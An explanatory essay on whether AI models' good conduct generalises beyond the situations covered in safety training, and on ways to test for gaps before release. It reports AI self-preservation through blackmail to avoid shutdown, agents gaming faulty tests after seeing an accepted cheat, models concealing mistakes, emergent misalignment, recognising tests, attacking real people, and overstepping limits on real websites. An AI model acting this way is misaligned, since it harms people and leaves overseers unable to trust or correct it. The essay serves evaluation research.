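In 1928 Hartshorne and May reported on experiments that gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in schoolwork, games and other settings. The correlation between a child's honesty in any two situations was only about 0.20, where 0 means that conduct in one doesn't help predict conduct in the other and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. In later experiments, even trivial features of a situation affected how people behaved. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*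 (2026) describes some in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Some philosophers and psychologists, known as situationists, concluded that character traits explain little of what people do. Their critics question the experiments or argue that a trait can include sensitivity to the situation.

Averaging over many situations makes people look much more consistent, as the psychologist Epstein found in work that *Change is Hard* (2026) describes. A standard formula shows why. If the correlation between any two situations is r, and each child's score is an average over k of them, then:

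correlation between two such averages = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.20 and ten situations in each average, the correlation between the two averages is 0.71, so ten tests of honesty would predict a child's average over ten other tests quite well. But as in the hidden-view problem, they would predict conduct in one particular new situation much less well, with a correlation of only 0.38.

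*Change is Hard* also reports that the way a person's behaviour varies is itself stable. A child who cheats on spelling tests but never at games may well do the same next year. If models are like this, an evaluator can map where a disposition fails, and the map is more useful than an average score.

The figures for language models look similar, though they measure different things. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is low but clearly above chance. This is unsurprisingly lower than the children's figure, because these tests cover a range of behavior from flattery to factual accuracy, not only honesty.

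*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared nine models on 11 traits, such as anger and fear, in five deployment contexts. No single ranking of the models held in all five, and about a fifth of the variation came from differences in how individual models reacted to each context. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), by contrast, tested 37 behaviours and found that models that did well on one tended to do well on all the others except self-preservation. So models seem to have something like a general character that varies a good deal by context. These correlations can't show whether the variation comes from gaps in training.

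### What the training covers

Companies seldom publish what their safety training contains, but Anthropic has described one large gap in its own. In 2025 the company tested models from several developers in fictional dilemmas where they acted as agents, using tools such as email to carry out a task on their own. Some models, including ones from the Claude 4 family, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of the environments used to train Claude 4 to be harmless were chats with a user, without tools.

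An agent's work can differ from a chat in its situations and in its scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and act over many steps. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes carrying good conduct over to new situations from carrying it over to a new scaffold. The blackmail tests changed both at once, so it is unclear from the failures alone which change mattered.

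Training can also leave gaps within the range it seems to cover. Developers assemble the training data from separate datasets, each aimed at one behaviour. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Chunky Post-Training* that each dataset also has accidental patterns, such as a format that appears with only one kind of answer. They found that models rejected true facts when a question came in a particular format, and they built a tool that traces such failures to specific training data. A developer who counted only topics would find those facts well covered and miss the problem with the format.

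### From chat to work with tools

Anthropic also ran a more controlled experiment on the step from chat to tools. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The habit had spread into wider misconduct. The researchers gave the models standard safety training on chat-like prompts and tested them both in chat and as agents. Misconduct fell to zero in the chat tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misconduct remained on some of the agent tests, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

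This fits the argument well, since the safety training covered chat and good conduct appeared in chat. But the models had learned their bad habits on coding tasks, which resemble agent work more than chat does. Misconduct may therefore have survived in agent work also because the bad training was strongest there, and not only because the good training was absent. An image classifier with a coverage gap is different, because it usually hasn't been trained to misname the objects it gets wrong.

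The same work suggests that other factors matter besides coverage. When the researchers told the models during training that reward hacking was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting, the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. The permission changed what the hacks implied about how the model should behave elsewhere, without adding any new situations to the training.

Kutasov and colleagues tested the coverage explanation more directly. They took the model that became Claude Sonnet 4, before its final training, and gave it several versions of safety training. The simplest used chats in which a user made a harmful request. Another kept the user's request but added tool descriptions and longer, more varied standing instructions. The tools were useless for the request, and the model never acted on its own. Even so, its behavior on the blackmail test and two similar ones improved faster during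 training than with the simplest version, a small but statistically significant effect. Because the tools and the instructions changed together, either could be responsible.

Their other experiments are harder to explain as a simple gap. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further and measured how often it acted harmfully on those tests, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

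| Further training | Amount | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Chats advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The second row would be surprising for a classifier, because roughly 10,000 examples of good conduct in almost the same situation removed only a third of the failures. The last row is more surprising, because training on conversations without tools fixed a failure in work with tools. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct, while training on similar dilemmas had not improved conduct on broader held-out tests.

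Kutasov and colleagues still think that gaps in safety training were largely responsible for the original blackmail. They hypothesize that where safety training is thin, a model falls back on what it learned from its initial training on huge amounts of text, including many stories about dangerous machines. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. That supports the hypothesis, but the table shows that what an example teaches can matter more than how closely it resembles the test.

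It may also be harder to carry safe conduct over to new tasks than to carry over the ability to do them. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, study this with a quantity called the Lipschitz constant:

Lipschitz constant = largest value of (change in the best way to act ÷ change in the task)

If the constant is high, a slightly different task can call for a very different action, so examples of one task are a poor guide to the next. Suppose a drone has to fly to a point behind a building. Moving the point by a metre hardly changes the direct route, but it can switch the safest route from the left side of the building to the right. Slutzky and colleagues prove for a simple class of control problems that the constant is often higher with a safety requirement than without, and that under some conditions the difference can be arbitrarily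 large.

Their experiments agree with the theory. The researchers trained a simulated drone and a small language model, Llama 3.2, to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was much harder to imitate on new tasks. Because the researchers chose the training tasks, they know what was missing, which makes this better evidence about coverage than most results from commercial models. However, safety here meant avoiding marked dangers and coping with disturbances, and honesty may not behave the same way.

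### One accepted cheat

A model's behavior can also change sharply without any change in its training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents had to solve programming problems that each came with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

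When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Further experiments varied what the agents saw. These results are all for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
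|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| Only a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |

This is strong evidence that the disposition to follow the rule depends on the situation, because the rule and the model's weights (the internal numbers set during training) were the same throughout. Someone who tested the model only by itself would have concluded that it usually obeys.

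Vaid did not examine the training data, which may have included many shared records, so the result isn't evidence of a gap in that data. The groups of agents had the same fixed weights, which rules out a difference in training between them but does not explain why training produced a model that responds to a record in this way. Vaid suggests that the accepted label may act as permission, or that the record may simply supply a working method. There is some support for both. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, and an unattributed snippet of cheating code, without any record, raised cheating among lone agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

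A surplus of training data could cause the same behaviour as a gap. If training often rewarded a model for copying code that had passed its tests, the model might copy an accepted cheat out of habit. To distinguish the two explanations, a developer could train one copy of the model on honest responses to shared records that contain accepted cheats, and a second copy on the same amount of ordinary coding. If only the first copy stopped cheating when given new problems and new kinds of record, a gap would be the more likely explanation.

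The weakness also does not appear in every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Anthropic may have trained it on similar situations, or its honesty may generalize further beyond its training.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a language model in one area can change its conduct in unrelated ones, which suggests that its dispositions are not only local habits. The most striking examples involve bad conduct. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews later work that produced the same effect in three other model families using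 bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports.

Training a model to behave well in one field can also improve its behavior in others. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models with the same amount of computing power. They trained one on standard data alone, and for the other they replaced 5% of that data with conversations about health that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. The second model did better on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of reward hacking in code and of deception. When the conversations came from many fields instead, the model trained on them beat the standard one on 44 of 53 tests and was significantly worse on only three. Its average gain across all 53 tests was 9.1 percentage points.

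This is the best evidence against treating a disposition as a set of separate cells. Madan and colleagues also found that training a network on varied views helped it handle views far from any of them. But a model could have a better average on 53 tests and still have holes.

How far a disposition spreads seems to depend on how the model interprets its training. Anthropic trained models on different documents about their values, then gave them all the same examples of preferences about cheese. The models then showed different preferences in fields such as art and transport, each in line with its own document. The company also reports that, after training on such a document, further training on simple one-reply conversations improved conduct in complicated agent tasks.

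Documents do not always have this effect, though. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one copy of a model on about 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs behaved well and another on documents in which they behaved badly, while a third copy skipped this step. On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the first copy did best and the second did worst. The difference was smaller on questions from a textbook, mostly absent in chat tests, and insignificant on average in agent tests.

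The fading looks much like the drop in the robots' success as their cameras turned. But the copies had no ordinary safety training, which might have strengthened or hidden the effect. Anthropic's stories also covered an AI's reasons and character in more detail, and together with documents about its intended values, they cut one model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Blackmail was also one of the two chat tests on which OpenAI's copies clearly differed, and the copy trained on text about good conduct did better.

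### Traits that appear only on cue

The same model can show both broad and local effects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. After training on insecure code, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave bad answers to about 20% of ordinary questions, but to 65% when the wording resembled the coding tasks.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common repairs remove the misconduct or only confine it. In one experiment, they trained models on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients and the rest safe. GPT-4o then answered ordinary questions without misconduct, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip. In other experiments, they mixed insecure code with good conversations, trained on good conversations after the insecure code, or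 included a harmless reason for wanting the code. The cue for misconduct was a request to format the answer as code or, in the last case, a mention of teaching materials.

| Model and training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good conversations | near zero | 0.41% |
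| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching purposes | near zero | 7.1% |

These models have holes in their good conduct, and the researchers know exactly what the training contained. The failures appear on inputs similar to the bad examples, not on inputs unlike anything in training. The training lacked examples of good conduct with the cue present, since the good conversations were ordinary chats and the bad examples were code. The case is therefore closer to the classifier that relied on chest drains than to one that had never seen an overturned bus.

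The third row also shows that the repair can work in situations it did not cover. After repair with ten thousand ordinary chats, the misconduct rate was 0.41% even with the coding cue, compared with the 65% that Betley and colleagues found without any repair. The two studies used different cues, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A rate of 0.41% could still matter in a product with millions of users, and a test with ordinary questions would miss it.

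### Whether tests share the gap

If developers write tests and training data with the same situations in mind, both will miss the same cases. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas similar to the blackmail test. The model's rate of blackmail fell to nearly zero, but according to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike that training. The test was no longer informative because the training now covered the same kind of situation. After Anthropic reported progress on the original blackmail tests, its researchers explored a wider range of simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

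But developers can avoid the problem. For most of their experiments, Kutasov and colleagues kept the blackmail tests deliberately unlike the training. MacDiarmid and colleagues found the persistent misconduct because they tested agents as well as chat.

A comparison between tests and actual use would be better evidence, and OpenAI has published one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had a new model write it instead. They counted the misconduct in these replies and compared it with the new model's misconduct after release. They also checked the company's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused misconduct in the past.

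For kinds of misconduct whose rate changed by at least half, the standard tests correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the replayed conversations did so 92% of the time. So good results on a company's standard tests may be weak evidence of how a new model's conduct will change in use.

The reason is probably different from the one in the argument by analogy. The difficult prompts came from real use, and the researchers did not check whether the prompts resembled the training data. The prompts were unrepresentative because the company chose ones that had fooled earlier models, much as ImageNet-V contains views chosen to fool ResNet-50. The study is therefore evidence of a gap between tests and use, but not of a gap between training and use.

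Replaying real conversations also missed some misconduct, such as using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but in use it did so in 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, not to the choice of conversations.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that a test result should apply only to the combination of model and software that produced it. In its experiments, the same scaffold raised one model to the top score on one measure and left another model's score unchanged. An evaluator therefore cannot apply a single correction for the scaffold to every model.

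### Where situations differ from poses

With poses, an evaluator can measure how far a test view is from the nearest training view and how much of the pose space a hole fills. Evaluators have no such measure for the situations a language model faces. Psychologists have proposed lists of features for describing situations. *PTCBENCH* (2026) mentions one called DIAMONDS, which has eight features, including duty, adversity and deception. Researchers have not agreed that these are the features that matter for a language model.

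Distance is an even harder problem, because situations that look far apart to people can be close together for a model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched Hitler's biography. Each example included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which was meant to keep the persona from spreading. Most of the trained copies nearly always claimed to be Hitler when given this instruction and almost never did without it. But they also often made the claim when told never to adopt unexpected characters, an instruction that an evaluator ranking situations by meaning would have put among the safest.

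The numbers a model computes internally may be a better measure. Zhang and colleagues found that the numbers computed for a question before the narrow training could help predict how badly the model would answer that question afterwards. This method resembles Cooper and colleagues' formula for ranking unseen orientations, but it requires access to the model's internals.

A classifier should recognize a bus from every angle, but good conduct should sometimes change with the situation. A model that helps a scientist share open data should not help someone share the private data of an app's users. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) builds training sets from cases where sharing is right and tests models on cases where it is not. The danger is that a disposition extends to situations where it is wrong, and more examples of the same good conduct could make this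 worse.

For this reason, an evaluator cannot treat every difference in behaviour as a hole. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained an agent to stay within a limit even when it would gain by breaking it. The agent's restraint carried over to new wordings and to separate limits for each account, and when its permission was widened, it used the extra room. An agent that never changed its behaviour would have failed that last test. Vaid's agents are a harder case because an accepted cheat could look like a change in the rules, though the written rule against cheating still applied.

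A list of situations for language models also has to include what happened earlier in the conversation. This isn't needed for a classifier that handles each picture separately, which will not misname an upright bus because the previous one was on its side. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%.

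Finally, a language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, unlike a classifier, which will misname a bus on the road if it misnames it in a test. This ability could hide a failure even when the test covers the right kind of situation.

### How well each premise holds

Developers almost certainly train dispositions in a limited range of situations, because nobody can list every situation in advance. A gap of this kind is documented for Claude 4. Anthropic has since added tools and more varied instructions to its training, so its current models should not be assumed to have the same gap.

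The evidence also supports the claim that a disposition does not reliably extend to unlike situations, though it sometimes does. Training in health conversations improved conduct in coding, so models do not learn good conduct separately for each situation. But conduct also changed sharply between chat and agent work, and between an empty record and one containing an accepted cheat. Missing training situations are a well-supported cause in the experiments of Slutzky and colleagues, a plausible partial cause of Claude 4's blackmail, and only one possible cause in Vaid's experiments.

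The premise that tests share the gaps in training is the weakest one as a general claim. It held when Anthropic trained a model on situations close to its own test, but failed when researchers tested agents that had been trained only in chat. OpenAI's comparison shows that a common kind of test can be a poor guide to how models behave in use, but for a different reason. Developers can change the choices that determine whether a particular test shares a gap, and outsiders cannot judge those choices without knowing which situations the training included.

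## Testing dispositions from many angles before release

The procedure for poses also works for a disposition if the evaluator picks one narrow enough to score, such as admitting one's own mistakes. In each test run, the model makes a mistake, gets evidence of it, such as a total that does not add up, and then has to report on its work. It passes if it mentions the mistake and fails if it states or implies that the work is right. The evidence matters because a model that never noticed its mistake is not being dishonest when it says the work is right.

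Hard tasks with known answers lead a model to make real mistakes, but not in every run. Inserting a mistake into the record of the model's earlier work is easier, though the model may detect that the mistake is not one it would make. Some runs should contain no mistake, because otherwise a model that apologises for everything would get a perfect score.

### Six axes and 1,215 cells

| Axis | Values |
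|---|---|
| Language | English, Spanish, Arabic, Mandarin, Swahili |
| Medium of the account | typed message, spoken summary, file |
| Conversation length | one exchange, ten, a hundred |
| Company | alone, people, other agents |
| Stakes | a clumsy sentence, a day's lost work, a wrong medical dose |
| Instructions | nothing about errors, "report every error", "keep the summary short and positive" |

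Existing work already tests some of these axes. RealityTest, a 2026 benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked, in five languages and in both text and speech. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, measures how 12 features of a model's surroundings change its rate of unsanctioned behaviour. The list of axes is still a guess about which differences affect a model's behaviour.

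The six axes give 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,215 cells. To measure combinatorial coverage, the evaluator counts pairs of values. Language forms 15 pairs with each of the other five axes, and those five form 9 pairs with one another in each of ten pairings:

(5 × 15) + (10 × 9) = 165 pairs

Covering every pair takes at least 15 scenarios, because the five languages and three media alone make 15 pairs and each scenario can include only one of those. Fifteen are enough if each language gets three scenarios that together use every value of the other axes once, in suitably different combinations from language to language.

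At 300 runs each, the 15 scenarios take 4,500 runs, while testing all the cells would take 364,500. By the rule of three, a cell with no failures in 300 runs probably has a failure rate below 1%. That limit applies to one cell at a time. If the true rate were 1% in all 15 cells, there would be a 53% chance that at least one showed no failures by luck. If none of the 15 cells shows a failure, the limit that holds for all of them at once, with 95% confidence, is about 1.9%.

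The 300 runs also need different tasks and different mistakes. Running one prompt 300 times tests only that prompt.

### What the saving gives up

The 15 scenarios leave 1,200 cells untested. They include every pair of values, but a hole may depend on three. Suppose the model hides mistakes only when other agents are present, the stakes are high and the instructions ask for a positive summary. That hole contains 45 cells. The three axes have 27 combinations of values, and 15 scenarios can cover at most 15 of them, so the evaluator could easily miss the hole. If language is one of the three axes, there are 45 combinations instead of 27, and at least 30 go untested.

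A failure is also hard to interpret, because any of the scenario's values, or some combination of them, could have caused it. The evaluator can change one value at a time and test again, but each cell has 14 neighbours that differ in one value, and testing them all takes another 4,200 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each feature. On this grid, a model that adds up separate effects has 15 numbers to estimate, so fitting it to 15 scenarios would leave no data to check it against.

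When software writes the scenarios, a new one takes little more effort than a repeat, so it makes sense to spread some runs more widely. If the evaluator spread 4,500 runs over all 1,215 cells, the 45-cell hole would get about 167 of them. A model that hid half its mistakes there would fail about 83 times, which would be easy to notice. But each cell would get only three or four runs, and even four clean runs leave a failure rate of up to 53% plausible. Wide testing is therefore better for finding holes, while 300 runs per cell are better for setting an upper limit on the failure rate in the situations that matter most.

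### Counting situations in safety training

A developer can audit its safety-training data with the same grid. The auditor labels each example on the six axes and counts those that reward the model for admitting a mistake it has made. The auditor counts general examples of honesty, such as refusing to invent a quotation, separately. A language model can do most of the labelling, but people should check the rare cells, as with poses.

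The auditor should also count examples that teach the opposite behavior. Training may include 2,000 chats in which the model admits a mistake and 50,000 coding tasks in which it gets full marks after omitting a mistake from its report, because the grader checked only the code. Counting only the good examples would show that coding has few of them, but it would miss the larger problem that training rewards concealment there.

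The result is a table of 165 pairs, each with a training count and a testing count. A low training count is a reason to test that pair early. It does not prove that there is a hole, because good conduct sometimes carries over from other training, as when Anthropic's training on advice chats improved conduct in work with tools. There seems to be no published example of such an audit.

As with counts of poses, outsiders can ask for the table, the labelling method and a sample from the rare cells without reading the rest of the training text. They should also ask whether any test scenarios resemble those used in training. Recent reviewers have had much less information. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied solely on Anthropic's own report.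 Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. However, they could not count training situations. They expect different terms for future reviews.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees before the final version exists, because some recent incidents arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it is working towards becoming such an evaluator. The argument is still a sound reason to audit training data, because a gap is easier to fill before training ends.

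### Using models to search for failures

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that tests one model with another, in October 2025. For error admission, a search would go like this:

1. The evaluator writes a seed instruction in plain words, such as "see whether the model mentions the wrong total when a colleague thanks it for the budget".
2. An auditor model plays the colleague and simulates any tools, over several turns.
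3. A judge model scores and summarises the conversation.
4. The evaluator reads the conversations with the worst scores.

Anthropic first ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models and found deception and attempts to undermine oversight, among other misconduct. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the simulations more realistic, so that models would be less likely to recognise them as tests. Anthropic reports using Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

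A set of 181 scenarios is small when it has to cover many kinds of misconduct, so an evaluator interested in error admission would need to write more scenarios. Because the auditor can steer the conversation towards a failure, Petri's results, like those of a pose search, are a poor measure of how common a failure is.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for measuring how often and how severely a model shows a particular behaviour. The evaluator describes the behaviour, and the software generates many scenarios for it, runs them and scores the results. The published results cover four behaviours in 16 models. The scores correlated strongly with the researchers' own labels and reliably separated ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately set up to misbehave. Anthropic points out that fixed tests can leak into the training data of later models, and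 generating new scenarios helps with this problem.

Bloom's frequency is an average over scenarios that a model wrote, and models may favor some kinds of scenario just as photographers favor some viewpoints. A model asked for a thousand situations in which an assistant has made a mistake might write mostly English chats about code. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the cell first, asking for scenarios inside it, and checking that they belong there.

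According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, uses reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to train investigator agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a described behaviour in models whose weights are public. When a behaviour is rare, an agent could try thousands of prompts without a single success to learn from. Transluce therefore calculates a propensity bound, a lower limit on how often and how strongly the model's replies fit the description.

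One standard way to get a lower limit on frequency uses a helper model that writes only replies showing the behaviour:

chance of the behaviour ≥ exp(average of ln(p ÷ q) over the helper's replies)

Here p is the probability that the tested model would write a given reply, and q is the probability that the helper would. If the tested model is typically a thousandth as likely as the helper to write these replies, it hides its mistake at least 0.1% of the time on that prompt. This method gives a lower bound on the failure rate, which complements the upper bound from the rule of three. A lower bound near zero doesn't show that failures are rare, because the helper may have written the wrong kind of reply.

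*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looks for failures where rules conflict in a developer's specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave. For example, "be open about mistakes" and "follow the user's instructions on style" conflict when a user wants a short, positive summary. The study generated over 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values and tested 12 leading models on them. In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, they broke their specifications 5 to 13 times as often. The study also found contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications themselves, so some disagreements call for a clearer rule rather than more training.

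Disagreement between models is useful because the evaluator can measure it without knowing the right answer. But suppose the models disagree strongly on a tenth of the scenarios and break the rules there 5 to 13 times as often as in the rest. Checking only that tenth would find 36% to 59% of the violations. The others would be in scenarios where the models mostly agree, which can happen because networks often share errors, as the tests on rotated objects showed.

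### Forecasting the worst query

A model that passes a few thousand tests may go on to answer billions of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how bad the worst of those queries will be. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour, rather than only recording whether the behaviour occurred. A query that has never caused a failure may still have a p of 0.1%. The highest values of p rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

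To make that regularity visible, Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a roughly straight line as that score rises. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to rarer queries.

Suppose an evaluator gives the model 1,000 queries about a finished task. One query in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing a concealed mistake, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. If p is that chance, −ln p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of 1.5. If the trend is a straight line on a log-log plot of −ln p against the number of queries, each further tenfold increase in queries divides −ln p by 1.5 again.

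| Rarity of the query | −ln p | Chance of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information and on choices about power and self-preservation. For the requests, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average miss was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off, but the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all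 the scores.

The other experiment is closer to error admission. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it questions with one good option and one bad. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. When no instructions in the sample had raised that probability above 50%, which is when an evaluator most needs a forecast, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. The questions were artificial, and a model may act differently when it writes freely than when it chooses between two options.

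Measuring small probabilities also takes many samples for anyone who can only read a model's replies. In one experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in all. In most of the other experiments, they computed the probability of one particular wording directly from the model.

The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same mixture as the sample. If the sample contains only chats, the ten highest scores all come from chats, and extending the line predicts only the worst chat. Suppose 5% of later use is handovers between agents, in which the model conceals 40% of its mistakes. If every handover followed a mistake, 100,000 queries would include 2,000 concealed mistakes that the line did not predict. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study this kind of change. Their method can replace much of the testing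 within a cell, but testers still have to list the cells.

### When a model recognises a test

A clean result is weaker evidence if the model noticed it was being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents results from tests before release. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 spent part of 96% of runs considering whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI also reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

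A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure, for which Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal numbers. In 43% of audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found a link in those numbers between recognizing a test and a particular choice the model made. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema finds almost nothing in Anthropic's published results about whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

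Without that information, an evaluator can only estimate how much evidence might be lost. If the affected runs are discarded, 300 clean runs with 43% affected leave 171, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.75%. If 96% are affected, only 12 runs remain and the limit is 22%. The 22% figure is probably too pessimistic, because a model may behave the same way even when it identifies a possible test. The remaining runs could also be unrepresentative, because a model is less likely to identify a possible test in a dull situation than in a dramatic one.

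Testing whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test would be better than discounting the results. The evaluator can run the same scenario in two versions, one with an obvious sign that it is a test, such as a company called Example Corp, and one with realistic names, files and tool responses. If the model admits its mistakes equally often in both, recognition probably matters little. Small differences take many runs to detect, and the evaluator needs about 770 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 3%.

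When a model recognizes that it is being tested, this weakens a clean result much more than a bad one. In July 2026, during a UK AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

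### Replaying real conversations

Replaying real conversations partly addresses the problem of models recognizing tests, because the conversations come from actual use. OpenAI's replays predicted changes in misconduct far better than its difficult prompts did. To test whether a new model admits errors, the developer would search its logs for conversations in which something exposed a mistake, cut each one just before the original model explained the mistake, and have the new model write that reply instead. Jones and colleagues likewise suggest building test sets from past use, or from a small trial with users, in the hope that past queries resemble future ones.

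In a replay, though, the new model has to admit a mistake that the older model made, in a style that may not be its own. This might be easier or harder for it than admitting a mistake it had just made. Simulated tools can also reveal that the situation is a test. And the logs cover only the ways people have used earlier products. If the developer has sold only a chat assistant, no number of replayed conversations will include a handover between agents.

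Dishonesty rates from logs should also be calculated over only the outputs where the model had something to confess. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in under 0.0002% of the model's outputs. In most outputs, a model has nothing to confess. If one output in a thousand followed a mistake, and all the dishonesty occurred in those outputs, the model could have concealed up to 0.2% of its mistakes and still produced the same figure. The figure also excludes any dishonesty the monitor missed.

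### Actions that came to light afterwards

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions Claude had already taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it does not name the organisations involved, so outsiders cannot easily check.

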